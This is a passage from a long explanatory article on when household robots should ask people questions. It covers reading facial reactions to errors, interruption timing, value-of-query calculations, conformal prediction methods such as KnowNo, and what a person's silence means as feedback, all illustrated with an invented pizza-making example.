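The button may have exaggerated the problem. Participants knew they could report a mistake after every turn, so they had less reason to show their displeasure. Talking about a recipe also gives people less to react to than watching a robot drop a box of pasta, as in the experiment by Stiber and colleagues. But a cook who gets the cheese one step early probably reacts more like someone hearing an irrelevant comment than someone watching the pasta fall. Janssens and colleagues describe earlier work that supports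 this, in which a model based on people's head and shoulder movements could detect a robot's technical failures but did less well when the robot broke social norms or the users were unfamiliar.

Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, may be better at using the whole scene. The benchmarks that *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* cites for them mostly test how well they perceive people and reason about social situations, not whether they can detect a robot's errors. These models might well identify that a player is upset about losing a life, but they can't detect annoyance from a face that doesn't show it.

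### Can context and calibration recover the signal?

Supporters of learning from reactions can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a household robot could have more information than a model that is shown only a stranger's face. It would have a record of what it had just done, could see the stuck lid, and would have weeks to learn how this particular cook looks when annoyed.

If the robot in the invented kitchen could use context to recognise and ignore three quarters of the cook's unrelated frowns without losing any of the relevant ones, a frown would raise the chance of an unwanted action to 33% rather than 19%. That would reverse half of the reduction caused by unrelated frowns. The system described in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* already combines reactions with the context of the error and feedback from the user.

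The webcam study offers some support, because every type of model did best when it had game or personal data as well as faces. But more data did not always help. The game data consisted of totals, such as how many lives a player had left at the end, so none of the models could match an upset look to the moment an alien hit the ship, as Candon did when she watched the clip. The study therefore did not test the kind of context that would solve the attribution problem.

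A more impressive result supports personal calibration. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) showed people 30 short videos. Twenty contained a mistake by a robot or a person, and ten were uneventful. A webcam filmed the viewers' faces from the front, and a neckband with two infrared cameras filmed their chins and cheeks from below. The researchers got usable data from 25 people and trained models on it to detect when someone was reacting to a mistake.

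| Source of the facial data | Accuracy on people not seen in training | Accuracy after training on 5% of the person's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 61% | 79% |
| Neckband | 66% | 85% |

About 58% of the video frames came from uneventful clips, so a model that always answered "no mistake" would have been right nearly as often as the webcam model was on new people. The 79% reached with 5% of one person's reactions is a large improvement over that baseline. By the frame counts, that 5% is only about 15 seconds of video per person.

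However, the researchers picked those 15 seconds at random from the same session they used for testing. A training moment could fall right beside a test moment, when the person had nearly the same posture and expression. The model could then do well by matching the two, without having learned what the person looks like when something goes wrong. It would be fairer to calibrate on one evening and test on another. The models in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* worked across varied interactions with the same person, which makes it more plausible that a calibrated model would pass that test.

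The participants also had nothing to do but watch videos. A robot would learn from calibration how the cook frowns, but not whether a frown is about the lid, and calibration can't help with a cook who shows no reaction.

To calibrate, the robot also needs examples of actions that it knows the cook didn't want. It could get them from a practice session with known preferences or by making mistakes on purpose, but otherwise it has to ask. Any reaction model goes out of date as the cook's reactions fade, so the robot would have to ask again from time to time to check whether a calm face still means what it used to.

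## What a question costs the person who is interrupted

Suppose a robot asks "Pepperoni or cheese next?" while the cook is pouring sauce. The cook can answer in a second or two. But they may then have to work out how much sauce they have already poured, they may pour too much, and they may like the robot a little less. These are all effects of the interruption, and they don't always rise and fall together. A badly timed question can annoy someone without slowing them down, and people may not mind spending a minute on a question that comes at a good time.

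Hearing a question can disrupt a person even if they never answer it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that put questions to busy people. It assigns one penalty for notifying the person and another for the time they spend answering, so a question that the agent withdraws before the person gets to it still incurs the first penalty. Likewise, a cook who ignores the robot's question may still lose their place in the recipe. The model also adds a penalty for every period that a task has to wait, which would also apply to a robot that stands idle instead of asking.

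A distracted cook may also give a worse answer. The value of 0.20 for the question about the next topping assumed that the cook would answer correctly 90% of the time. If a cook who is pouring sauce answers correctly only 75% of the time, asking raises the robot's chance of fetching the right tub from 70% to 75%, so the question is worth only 0.05, and at 70% accuracy it is worth nothing.

### Interrupting between steps

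Much of the evidence on timing comes from people working at computers. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where each step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most people agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that people divided differently.

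Sixteen people then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web for publications. Now and then a news story filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for it before going back to work. In the editing task, the best time to interrupt was just after someone had corrected a mistake, and the worst was while they were correcting one.

Annoyance was 56% higher when the program interrupted people at the worst moments than at the best, and they rated it 43% more respectful of their work at the best moments. But timing had no significant effect on how long they spent on the main task or the news story, or on how quickly they got back to work. The log recorded events only to the nearest second, so it could have missed a short delay in getting back to work.

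The advantage of interrupting at the best moment rather than a random one was also weaker than it looks from the averages. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but the paper does not list this among its significant differences. The pop-up covered the video people were trying to watch, so it probably made bad timing worse than it would be in a kitchen, where a robot's spoken question wouldn't block anyone's view of the food.

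Other experiments did find that badly timed interruptions hurt performance. Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions during tasks such as adding and counting with interruptions between them. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which people worked more slowly, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted during a task than when interrupted at natural breakpoints.

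Banerjee, Silva and colleagues point out in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) that research on physical tasks often finds no such loss. One explanation is that the main task stays visible, so people can choose when to switch. A cook can finish pouring before answering, but someone whose screen is covered by a news story can't finish typing their sentence.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 42 people who built wooden structures in a mock factory and took breaks in a room with a couch and a television. A mobile robot occasionally came in to ask for help. For some participants, it waited a random time before interrupting. For others, a hidden operator watched through the robot's camera and chose when it should interrupt. For the rest, the robot timed its interruptions using a model based on the person's gaze, posture and nearby objects.

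The robot that took account of people's availability interrupted less often and at better moments. It did its own work more efficiently, and people rated it as more considerate, but their own building output was not significantly better. In physical work, bad timing may therefore slow the robot and reduce people's goodwill toward it without making them noticeably less productive.

It is easier to tell whether a person is on a couch or building a wooden structure than to spot a pause between two toppings. Even the study's two human operators disagreed about what counted as a good moment to interrupt, and one was more reluctant to do so than the other despite similar instructions.

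Losing a person's goodwill matters even if the task gets done on time. In an exploratory study with Space Invaders, Candon found that people's views of how helpful a co-player was had more to do with impressions, such as how annoying it was, than with how many points it scored for them.

A robot that saves all its questions until the end avoids interrupting people, but they then have to remember what they were doing and why. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared questions that a household robot asked during an activity with questions it asked afterwards. It found only tentative evidence that asking during the activity was more of a burden. In interviews, some people said they accepted the pauses because they didn't want to rely on memory later, while others preferred to work without interruption. One participant had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about an earlier one.

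### How often to ask, and who decides

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon by arranging pairs of paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square. Simon could request a particular example by asking the teacher to replace one of the two pieces. Each person taught Simon in four ways.

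| When Simon asked | What some teachers disliked |
|---|---|
| Never | It was dull |
| After every example they labelled | It bombarded them with questions and left them a smaller role |
| When their last example had taught it nothing, or few useful examples remained | The questions seemed random |
| When they said, "Do you have any questions?" | It took longer, and they sometimes forgot to offer |

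When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the concept exactly. It learned significantly better in all three modes with questions, and those modes did not differ significantly from one another. So asking after every example brought no clear benefit over asking selectively.

Some teachers liked constant questions, and one said this mode was easy "because I didn't have to think". But when the researchers made people choose between the last two modes in the table, two thirds preferred to decide for themselves when Simon could ask. A kitchen robot could likewise wait for the cook to invite questions. The cook would then pick a convenient moment, so the robot wouldn't have to detect one. However, a busy cook is even more likely to forget to invite them than someone whose only job is teaching.

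Useless questions may also make people less willing to answer useful ones. Simon could request only one change at a time, so it sometimes asked for an example it could already classify before reaching one it needed. Teachers often noticed this, and in the mode where Simon decided when to ask, most of the questions they declined were uninformative. Cakmak and colleagues recommend avoiding such questions because they could make people less confident that answering is worthwhile.

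Questions didn't save the teachers any time overall, because the teachers kept going after Simon had finished learning. If the robot had told them when it had learned enough, the time saved might have made up for the time its questions took.

Everyone started with the mode without questions, and everyone taught the same concept in a given mode, so some of the differences between modes may reflect practice or an easier concept. The teachers' complaints show that frequent questions can be irritating even to people with no other work to do, but not how much concentration a cook would lose when interrupted.

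### What people give in response to a reminder

A reminder to give feedback takes less effort to answer than most questions, because the person doesn't have to consider a particular choice. Candon told AIhub that people playing Space Invaders gave the robot little feedback because they were focused on the game, and that constant reminders might make them play worse.

Candon studied how a robot should use its reminders by having 72 people play the six Space Invaders games with Nao described earlier. They could press one key for "good job" and another for "bad job". She excluded one person who pressed the keys continuously, leaving 71. Nao gave one reminder in each of the third and fourth games, the first two in which its spaceship crossed over to help.

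Candon varied the timing and wording of the reminder. Some players heard it before the spaceship's first crossing, and others heard it after the ship had returned to its own side. Nao talked either about itself ("so I am a better player") or about the pair ("so we are a better team"). Each of the four resulting groups had 17 or 18 players.

| Feedback after the reminder | Reminder before the new behaviour | Reminder after it |
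|---|---|---|
| Signals per minute, over the next ten seconds | 22.03 | 11.99 |
| Seconds until the first signal | 3.24 | 6.35 |

The rates amount to nearly four presses in ten seconds with the early reminder and two with the late one. Candon had expected people to respond faster to the late reminder, by which time they would have seen something to comment on. She suspects the early reminder worked better because it drew attention to behaviour that was about to happen, whereas nothing new followed the late one.

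The robot was doing different things after the two reminders, which could also explain the gap. Candon therefore compared both groups over the same ten seconds of the game, starting at the early reminder. Players who had just heard it gave 22.27 signals a minute, compared with 6.85 for those who had not yet heard one, so the reminder itself seems to have made a large difference.

The two timing groups already differed in how much feedback they gave in the first two games, before any reminders. Candon adjusted for this using four other measures, including how much feedback people gave in the tutorial and how agreeable they were, so the results depend partly on how well that adjustment worked.

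The effect was also brief, and timing made no significant difference to the amount of feedback over whole games. In the ten seconds after a reminder, the rate fell from 19.78 signals a minute in the third game to 14.24 in the fourth, a drop of 28%. Candon takes this to mean that reminders lose their effect with repetition, much as people's reactions to a robot weaken over time. The spaceship's visits were also no longer new by then, which could have caused the drop too.

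People had a better opinion of the robot when it said "we" instead of "I", although they did not give it more feedback. They rated its annoyance 1.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 when it said "I". They also felt that their feedback had been more helpful. Changing a few words is an unusually easy way to reduce one part of the burden of being interrupted.

Neither the timing nor the wording of the reminders affected how distracting people said it was to give feedback. But every group heard reminders, so the study can't show whether a robot that gave none would have been less distracting. It also measured how much feedback people gave but not how good it was. Players pressed "good job" for 83.5% of their signals, and some of the quick presses after a reminder may have been responses to the prompt more than judgements of the robot. If so, useful feedback would have increased less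 than the number of presses did.

### Asking now, later or never

To decide when to ask, the robot has to compare what a question is worth with what it costs at each moment. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz worked on the same problem for computer alerts. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (posted online in 2013) assigns a cost to interrupting a person in each state of attention, then weights each cost by the probability that the person is in that state:

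expected cost of asking = sum over states of [ cost in that state × probability of that state ]

Suppose the penalty for asking a question is 0.30 while the cook is pouring sauce and 0.05 during a pause. If the robot is 80% sure that the cook is pouring, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. This is more than the 0.20 the question is worth, so the robot should keep quiet for now. If it were 50% sure, the expected penalty would be 0.175, and asking would be slightly better than never asking.

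The robot may do better still by waiting. It can calculate each option's net value and choose the option with the highest. In the next table, we assume the robot knows the cook is pouring.

| Option | Value of the query | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask now | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Ask at the next pause, if waiting loses nothing | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ask at the next pause, if waiting halves the value | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
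| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A question can lose value while the robot waits because the robot may have to act in the meantime. If it has already brought the pepperoni, the answer can't prevent that trip but may still help with the next one. In this example, waiting is worthwhile even if the question loses half its value, but the robot should drop the question if its value falls below 0.05.

The robot should ask now rather than wait only when waiting would lose more of the question's value than it would save in disruption to the person. Here waiting reduces the disruption by 0.25, so a question worth 0.20 can never justify interrupting the pouring. But suppose the answer also settles the order for the next two pizzas, which raises the question's value to 0.60. If waiting halves that value, asking now yields a net 0.30 and asking later yields 0.25, so the robot should interrupt.

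The next pause might also come too late. If there were a 50% chance of this, waiting to ask the 0.60 question would yield only 0.275 on average, even if the question kept its full value, so the robot should ask at once. It loses nothing by waiting to ask the 0.20 question, since asking that one during the pouring was never worthwhile.

The robot's task can also delay a question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) notes that a robot holding an unstable object may have to reach a safe point before it speaks. It then has to connect the answer to the state it resumes work from.

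Estimating the costs is the hard part. The figures 0.30 and 0.05 are invented, and a real robot would have to estimate its own from how people respond. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on phone and computer notifications, describes an early system by Horvitz and colleagues that used a person's activity and calendar to estimate the cost of interrupting them with a phone call. It also reports a study by Rosenthal and colleagues in which people differed in how much they minded interruptions in the same situation, such as at work. A robot that used the same costs for everyone would therefore ask some people too often and others too rarely.

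Some recent robots use a simpler estimate based on how long ago they last asked. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the cost is high immediately after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. With n possible goals, the robot asks when:

entropy of its belief > cost at that moment × log(n)

The highest entropy the belief can have is log(n), so the robot in effect asks when its uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum, exceeds the current cost. A robot that is 70% sure of one topping and 30% sure of another has 88% of the maximum uncertainty. If the cost starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a minute to a minimum of 0.3, the robot will wait just over a minute before it asks again. If it is 95% sure, its uncertainty is 29% of the maximum, so it never asks.

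Spacing questions with a timer prevents a stream of them, but it doesn't account for whether the cook is pouring or resting. The rule also depends on uncertainty rather than the value of the answer, so the robot can still ask useless questions.

Another approach is to limit the number of questions. *PACT* (2026), which concerns a robot that helps someone over many household tasks, sets a daily budget for questions. Some of the methods it tests tell a language model the budget and how many questions the robot has already asked that day, then have the model decide whether to ask another. A budget limits interruptions, but a robot that uses its last question at breakfast can't ask a better one at dinner.

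Even a robot that never asks can lose a person's goodwill if it keeps making the same mistake. Candon told AIhub that people will stop using a robot if they still have to correct it about where the blankets go after three days. Never asking has a net value of zero only because the calculation counts those repeated mistakes in the value of the question. A robot that considered only the next tub would leave out most of those mistakes.

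### Voice, gaze or a squeeze on the wrist

A cook who is looking at the chopping board can still hear a spoken question, but they will hear it whether or not they are ready for it. A silent signal is easier to ignore. In Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz's *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, a robot named Simon used gestures instead of speech to ask a teacher about a demonstration, which works only if the teacher is watching.

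A robot can also make its intentions visible so that people can correct it without being asked. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) tested a gaze display designed to help people understand what a robot was doing. When the robot made a mistake, the 33 participants told it to stop after an average of 9.47 seconds with this display and 10.32 seconds with ordinary displayed eyes. This 0.85-second gain also depends on the person looking at the robot.

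In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) combined a display people could check when they liked with an alert they would notice while looking elsewhere. A headset drew the robot arm's likely paths over the room, showing more probable ones in brighter orange. When the robot needed help, a wristband squeezed the person's wrist and vibrated to suggest a direction for steering the arm, such as up or down.

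The robot sent these alerts at decision points. If it is carrying a cup towards two shelves, the paths to both look much the same at first, so it doesn't yet need to know which shelf the person wants. Near the shelves the paths separate, and a wrong guess becomes costly. The robot measures this as follows:

urgency = sum over goals of [ belief in the goal × (value of the best action for that goal − value of the robot's planned action) ]

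In the pizza example, the robot plans to fetch pepperoni. There is a 70% chance that this is right and loses nothing, and a 30% chance that it loses 1 because the robot should have fetched cheese. The urgency is therefore 0.30, which is also the value of asking if the cook always answered correctly. The robot alerts the person when the urgency passes a fixed threshold, which serves as the interruption cost.

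Ten people used a joystick to help the arm with four tasks, including placing a coffee cup and avoiding an obstacle, while playing a computer game in which they had to keep the mouse on a moving target. Each person tried the headset alone, the wristband alone, both together, and an ordinary screen that showed the robot's beliefs and gave its alerts as text beside the game.

People scored significantly higher in the game when they had the wristband, with or without the headset. The screen display also alerted them at decision points, so knowing when the robot needed help can't be the only reason for the higher scores. The wristband's squeeze probably let them keep their eyes on the target until the robot needed help, whereas the screen display gave them something else to watch.

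People also spent the least time steering the robot when they used the wristband and headset together. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the screen. Mullen and colleagues report that the combination also improved "teaching efficiency", which they define as the robot's final belief in the correct goal divided by the steering time. Much of that improvement could therefore come from the shorter time, even if the robot learned no more.

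The study was small, and some participants found the headset uncomfortable. The researchers suggest that a wristband with an ordinary screen might work about as well. They did not test a spoken alert, so the results don't show whether a squeeze interrupts people less than a voice does.

The alerts also came whenever the robot needed input, regardless of what was happening in the game. A robot could time its alerts better by looking ahead. If it can tell that it will have to choose between two shelves in ten seconds, and the person has a free moment now, it should squeeze their wrist now instead of waiting until it has to choose.

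## When no question is needed

Candon notes that how an interaction is going is sometimes obvious and not worth asking about, but a robot needs some grounds for concluding that. It might work out that no answer would change what it does next, or that a test based on its past mistakes leaves only one action. It might also notice that a cook hasn't objected. That is the easiest of these grounds to use, but also the easiest to get wrong, because a cook who is happy with the robot and one who has given up complaining can look much the same.

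### When no answer would change the action

In the earlier example, a question was worth nothing to a robot that was 95% sure of pepperoni, with answers that were right 90% of the time. Even after hearing "cheese", its belief in pepperoni would be:

0.95 × 0.10 ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 68%

When the two possible mistakes are equally bad, asking a single question does not help if the robot is at least as confident in its first choice as in the answer.

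But if the cook's errors are independent, two "cheese" answers in a row would cut the robot's belief in pepperoni to 19% and change its choice. Asking twice is therefore worth about 0.03, though asking once is worth nothing. That is still less than the 0.05 deducted for one question at a quiet moment in the earlier example, so the robot should not ask unless the answers also affect later pizzas.

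Higher stakes alone don't make the question worthwhile. If the wrong topping lost 20 points and the robot had to pick one of the two, it would still pick pepperoni after either answer. A large penalty can make the question worthwhile when the robot also has a safe option. Suppose the robot sprinkles the topping itself and nobody can undo it. The right topping earns 1, the wrong one loses 20, and leaving the tub for the cook earns 0.

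Without asking, sprinkling the pepperoni is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the robot leaves the tub. If it asks, it sprinkles only after hearing "pepperoni". The cook wants pepperoni and says so with probability 0.855, and wants cheese but says "pepperoni" with probability 0.005:

value of the query = 0.855 × 1 − 0.005 × 20 − 0 = 0.755

So even with the same belief and the same cook, a question that was worth nothing when the robot was fetching a tub is worth a lot when the robot is about to do something irreversible. Myers and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, where it is worth bothering a person to avoid an accident.

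All of this assumes that the robot deserves its 95%, which the robot that misread the crowded counter did not.

### Acting when one option survives

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that doesn't take a model's confidence at face value. It uses examples with known answers to turn confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, works like this:

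1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. Beforehand, the researchers ran the first two steps on N scenarios and labelled the right option in each. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option.
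4. They sort the scores from low to high. If they will accept a failure rate of ε, the cutoff q is the score in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

In an invented example with 19 labelled scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, the cutoff is the 17th lowest score, since 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with at least 20% confidence. With 72% on pepperoni and 21% on cheese, it keeps both and asks. With 85% on pepperoni and 11% on cheese, it keeps only the pepperoni and fetches it.

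If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It has a 17 in 20 chance of falling at or below the cutoff, so the right option is kept 85% of the time. This proof doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters whatever they stood for, the plans still met the target, but the robot would have asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

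For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. The researchers tested this version on an arm that sorted toy food for a simulated person who preferred healthy food. They tested the single-step version on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The alternative rule in the table adds options, most likely first, until their confidences add up to a set total.

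| Test | Rule | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Rival rule | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never ask | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Rival rule | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Never ask | 51% | Never |

KnowNo asked clearly fewer unnecessary questions than the rival method, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers had deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so it might ask fewer questions in a more realistic kitchen.

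The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the objects properly, and that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. The last assumption failed in the office kitchen, where 87% of the plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

A single surviving option doesn't by itself show that the robot has an 85% chance of being right, because the guarantee is an average over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks. In the office kitchen, the robot acted without asking about a third of the time. If it failed in 15% of all scenarios and every failure fell in that third, it would satisfy the guarantee but be wrong about 45% of the time when it didn't ask. Nothing suggests that it did so badly.

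KnowNo also doesn't factor in the stakes. A robot using it will ask whether to fetch the olives or the mushrooms when the cook is about to use both, a question that the first test would reject as worthless. But KnowNo gives some protection against the confident misreading that the first test can't detect. If some of the labelled examples came from cooks who hate crowded counters, the robot's mistakes about those cooks would raise the cutoff and let more options through.

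### When the robot has no list of plans

KnowNo relied on a language model that chose from a short list of sentences. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These robots have no such list to narrow down, and their errors often build up as the arm drifts off course.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tried conformal prediction on one of these models, π0-FAST, which writes each short burst of movement as a string of tokens. They reduced each string to a single uncertainty score and set a threshold meant to miss no more than 20% of the steps at which the robot needed help. On familiar tasks, the version that used entropy as its uncertainty score met that target, catching 82% of those steps. But only about a third of its requests came when the robot needed help, so most would have been unnecessary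 interruptions.

A small neural network that read the uncertainty token by token did far better. It caught 78% of the steps, and 80% of its requests were warranted, but it comes with no guarantee. It was also trained on an expert's step-by-step labels, which Karli and colleagues admit are subjective. When they moved the objects or introduced new ones, as often happens in a kitchen, the conformal guarantee no longer applied, because the new scenes didn't come from the same source as the calibration data.

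*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned model of the world, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then picks from the descriptions or chooses "none of the above". If a single movement is the only option left after the conformal test, the robot performs it. If several options are left, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take the controls and show it what to do.

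A robot that considers too few options can easily mistake an ambiguous instruction for a clear one. In one example, the user says to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and every movement the robot samples goes to the right. The model would readily pick the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues have it first list what the person might mean, including that they are left-handed, which makes "none of the above" a plausible answer.

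In a test with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit. But each spoken question counted as only one step of intervention, which gives little weight to how disruptive a question can be for someone who is busy, such as a cook pouring sauce. The experiments used diffusion policies, a different way of generating movements, though the researchers say the method would also work with vision-language-action models.

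In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for asking for help according to how often the robot fails the whole task. The robot estimates how far its next movement would be from an expert's, and asks for help when the estimate exceeds the threshold. To choose the threshold, they try many values on practice tasks and count the failures. If the acceptable failure rate is 20%, 50 runs at that rate should produce about ten failures. Four or fewer would occur less than 2% of the time, so such a result is good evidence that the true failure rate is acceptable. They make the test stricter to account for the number of values tried, then pick the passing value at which the robot asks for help least often.

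In simulation, this raised π0-FAST's average success rate from 62.8% to 72.0%, but the robot asked at 49% of its decision points. The "expert" was another trained program, so the test didn't show whether a person would mind being asked that often. Liu and colleagues also store each correction for the robot to use later, which changes its behaviour enough that they have to recalibrate with fresh tasks after every update.

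Researchers can see whether a block is in a hole, but only the cook can tell them whether the cheese came at the right time. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting labelled examples from the people it lives with, who would state their true intentions during an early phase. The robot would have to ask questions before it could safely act without asking, as it would when calibrating on a person's face. A designer might be tempted to avoid those questions by having the robot treat every action that gets no response as approved.

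### Whose silence means approval

Some dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog can take the lack of a treat as a sign that it did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, not being scolded suggests to the dog that it did well. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) includes this difference in a model of how people train software agents.

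In their model, the person first judges whether an action was right, and misjudges it with probability e. They then decide whether to respond. Let g be their chance of staying silent when they think the action was right, and b their chance of staying silent when they think it was wrong:

P(silence | right action) = (1 − e) × g + e × b

P(silence | wrong action) = e × g + (1 − e) × b

The next table applies this to four invented cooks who have "good job" and "bad job" buttons. Each cook misjudges 10% of the robot's actions, and 10% of the robot's actions are unwanted.

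| The cook's habit | g | b | Chance that the action was unwanted, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually presses one button or the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Praises but seldom complains | 0.1 | 0.9 | 34% |
| Complains but seldom praises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Seldom presses anything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

Candon's learning method, PIE, treats a missing press as no information. That would be correct for the first and last cooks, but the second cook's missing press is a warning and the third's is some reassurance, and PIE would use neither.

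Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions by the kinds of feedback the trainer gave. In 125 the trainer mostly praised, in 93 they gave both kinds of feedback, and in three they seldom gave either. Only six sessions fitted the pattern in which silence means approval, so a robot that assumed this would have been wrong in nearly every session. However, these trainers had nothing to do but teach, and a busy cook may be much more likely to give no feedback.

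A robot can also learn a person's feedback habits during the task. If a cook presses "good" after most deliveries that turn out to be right and nothing after wrong ones, the robot can begin to treat silence as a sign of a mistake. Loftin and colleagues found that algorithms that accounted for the trainer's strategy needed less feedback than ones that treated each press as a numerical reward.

Telling people how the robot will interpret their silence can make their feedback less useful. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* with 26 people who judged moves in videos of Pac-Man and were silent about 30% of the time on average. On the harder of two boards, a program that learned without any feedback averaged 354 points, and feedback given under open-ended instructions raised the average to 413. The average was only 371 when the researchers told people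 that silence would count as approval, and 410 when they said it would count as disapproval. So a robot in a kitchen may learn least from the most natural arrangement, in which the cook speaks up only if something is wrong.

Designers of text-based systems face the same choice. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model classifies people's replies as feedback. It is instructed to count moving on to the next stage as positive, but to lean towards negative if a reply sounds neutral. Somebody had to choose these rules, because neither follows from the data, and they may not suit every user.

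### Why contented and resigned people both go quiet

Even one person's silence can mean different things at different times. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced a learning method called COACH, argues that people judge an action against what the learner has been doing. A trainer may praise an improvement warmly and then say less and less as it becomes routine.

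Suppose a cook reacts to how much better or worse a delivery is than the robot's average, where a correct delivery scores 1 and a wrong one 0. When the robot is right half the time, a correct delivery is 0.5 above average, and the cook may say "good job". Once the robot is right 95% of the time, a correct delivery is only 0.05 above average, and the cook stops praising it. A mistake is now 0.95 below average, so the cook would probably react to one, and silence after a delivery is decent evidence that nothing went wrong.

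But the same rule applies to a robot that is nearly always wrong. If it gets the order right only 5% of the time, each new mistake falls short of expectations by just 0.05, and a cook who expects mistakes doesn't react to them. The robot sees a quiet person in both kitchens, so it can't tell from the silence whether it is doing well. Cui and colleagues mention that their face-reading system didn't account for changing expectations.

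The decline in explicit feedback mentioned earlier, which Candon takes from Li and colleagues (2013), has more than one possible explanation. People may stop giving feedback once they are satisfied, a finding Candon cites from Isbell and Shelton's (2001) work on a chat-room agent called Cobot. But people also get tired, busy or used to the robot, and their faces become less expressive, as the recordings described earlier showed. A robot therefore can't safely treat growing silence alone as a sign of success. Loftin and colleagues mention research in which a learner's mistakes brought more feedback, so silence may be a somewhat better sign when the person is still paying attention.

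Some people show little reaction from the start. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (2016) noted clear differences in how expressive participants were. If a robot assumes that an unexpressive person is content, it becomes more confident each time the person doesn't frown at an unwanted action.

Suppose a robot starts with a 50% belief that the cook minds getting the cheese first. It assumes that a cook who minds will frown half the time, and that one who doesn't mind will never frown. After ten calm deliveries, its belief that the cook minds falls to 0.1%. If the robot had also allowed a one in five chance that this cook never frowns at anything, its belief after the same ten deliveries would be 17%. More calm deliveries would leave it there, so the robot would learn nothing more by watching the cook's face.

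The robot could check whether a cook's reactions are muted by varying what it does. Candon suggests that it may be a good time to ask if an agent tries different actions and the person's nonverbal behaviour doesn't change. If the cook looks the same whether the cheese comes first or last, they may not care about the order, or they may have a preference that their face doesn't show.

### Asking when everything seems fine

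A scheduled check is a question that the robot asks at set intervals, however content the person seems. A deviation trigger can't replace it, because a person who only appears calm shows no unusual reaction to set the trigger off. Calculating the value of a query can't replace it either, because a robot that puts the chance of a problem at 0.1% will conclude that asking is worth nothing. The designer therefore has to fix the schedule in advance and not let the robot cancel checks it considers unnecessary.

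The robot whose belief that the cook minds had reached 17% could learn from one answer what it could not learn from any number of calm faces. If answers are right 90% of the time, "I'd rather have it later" would raise that belief to 64%, and "first is fine" would lower it to 2%. Asking would raise the chance of a right delivery from 83% to 90%. If each right delivery scores 1, this adds about 0.07 per delivery, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for asking during a pause. If the robot asked while the cook was pouring sauce, the penalty would be 0.30, and it would need five deliveries to break even.

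The robot needs few checks in this example because it makes the same mistake every time, so one question on the right subject exposes it. Checks are a poor way to find scattered mistakes. If one in ten of the deliveries that seem fine is unwanted, at random, the robot needs seven randomly timed checks for an even chance of finding one, and 22 for a 90% chance.

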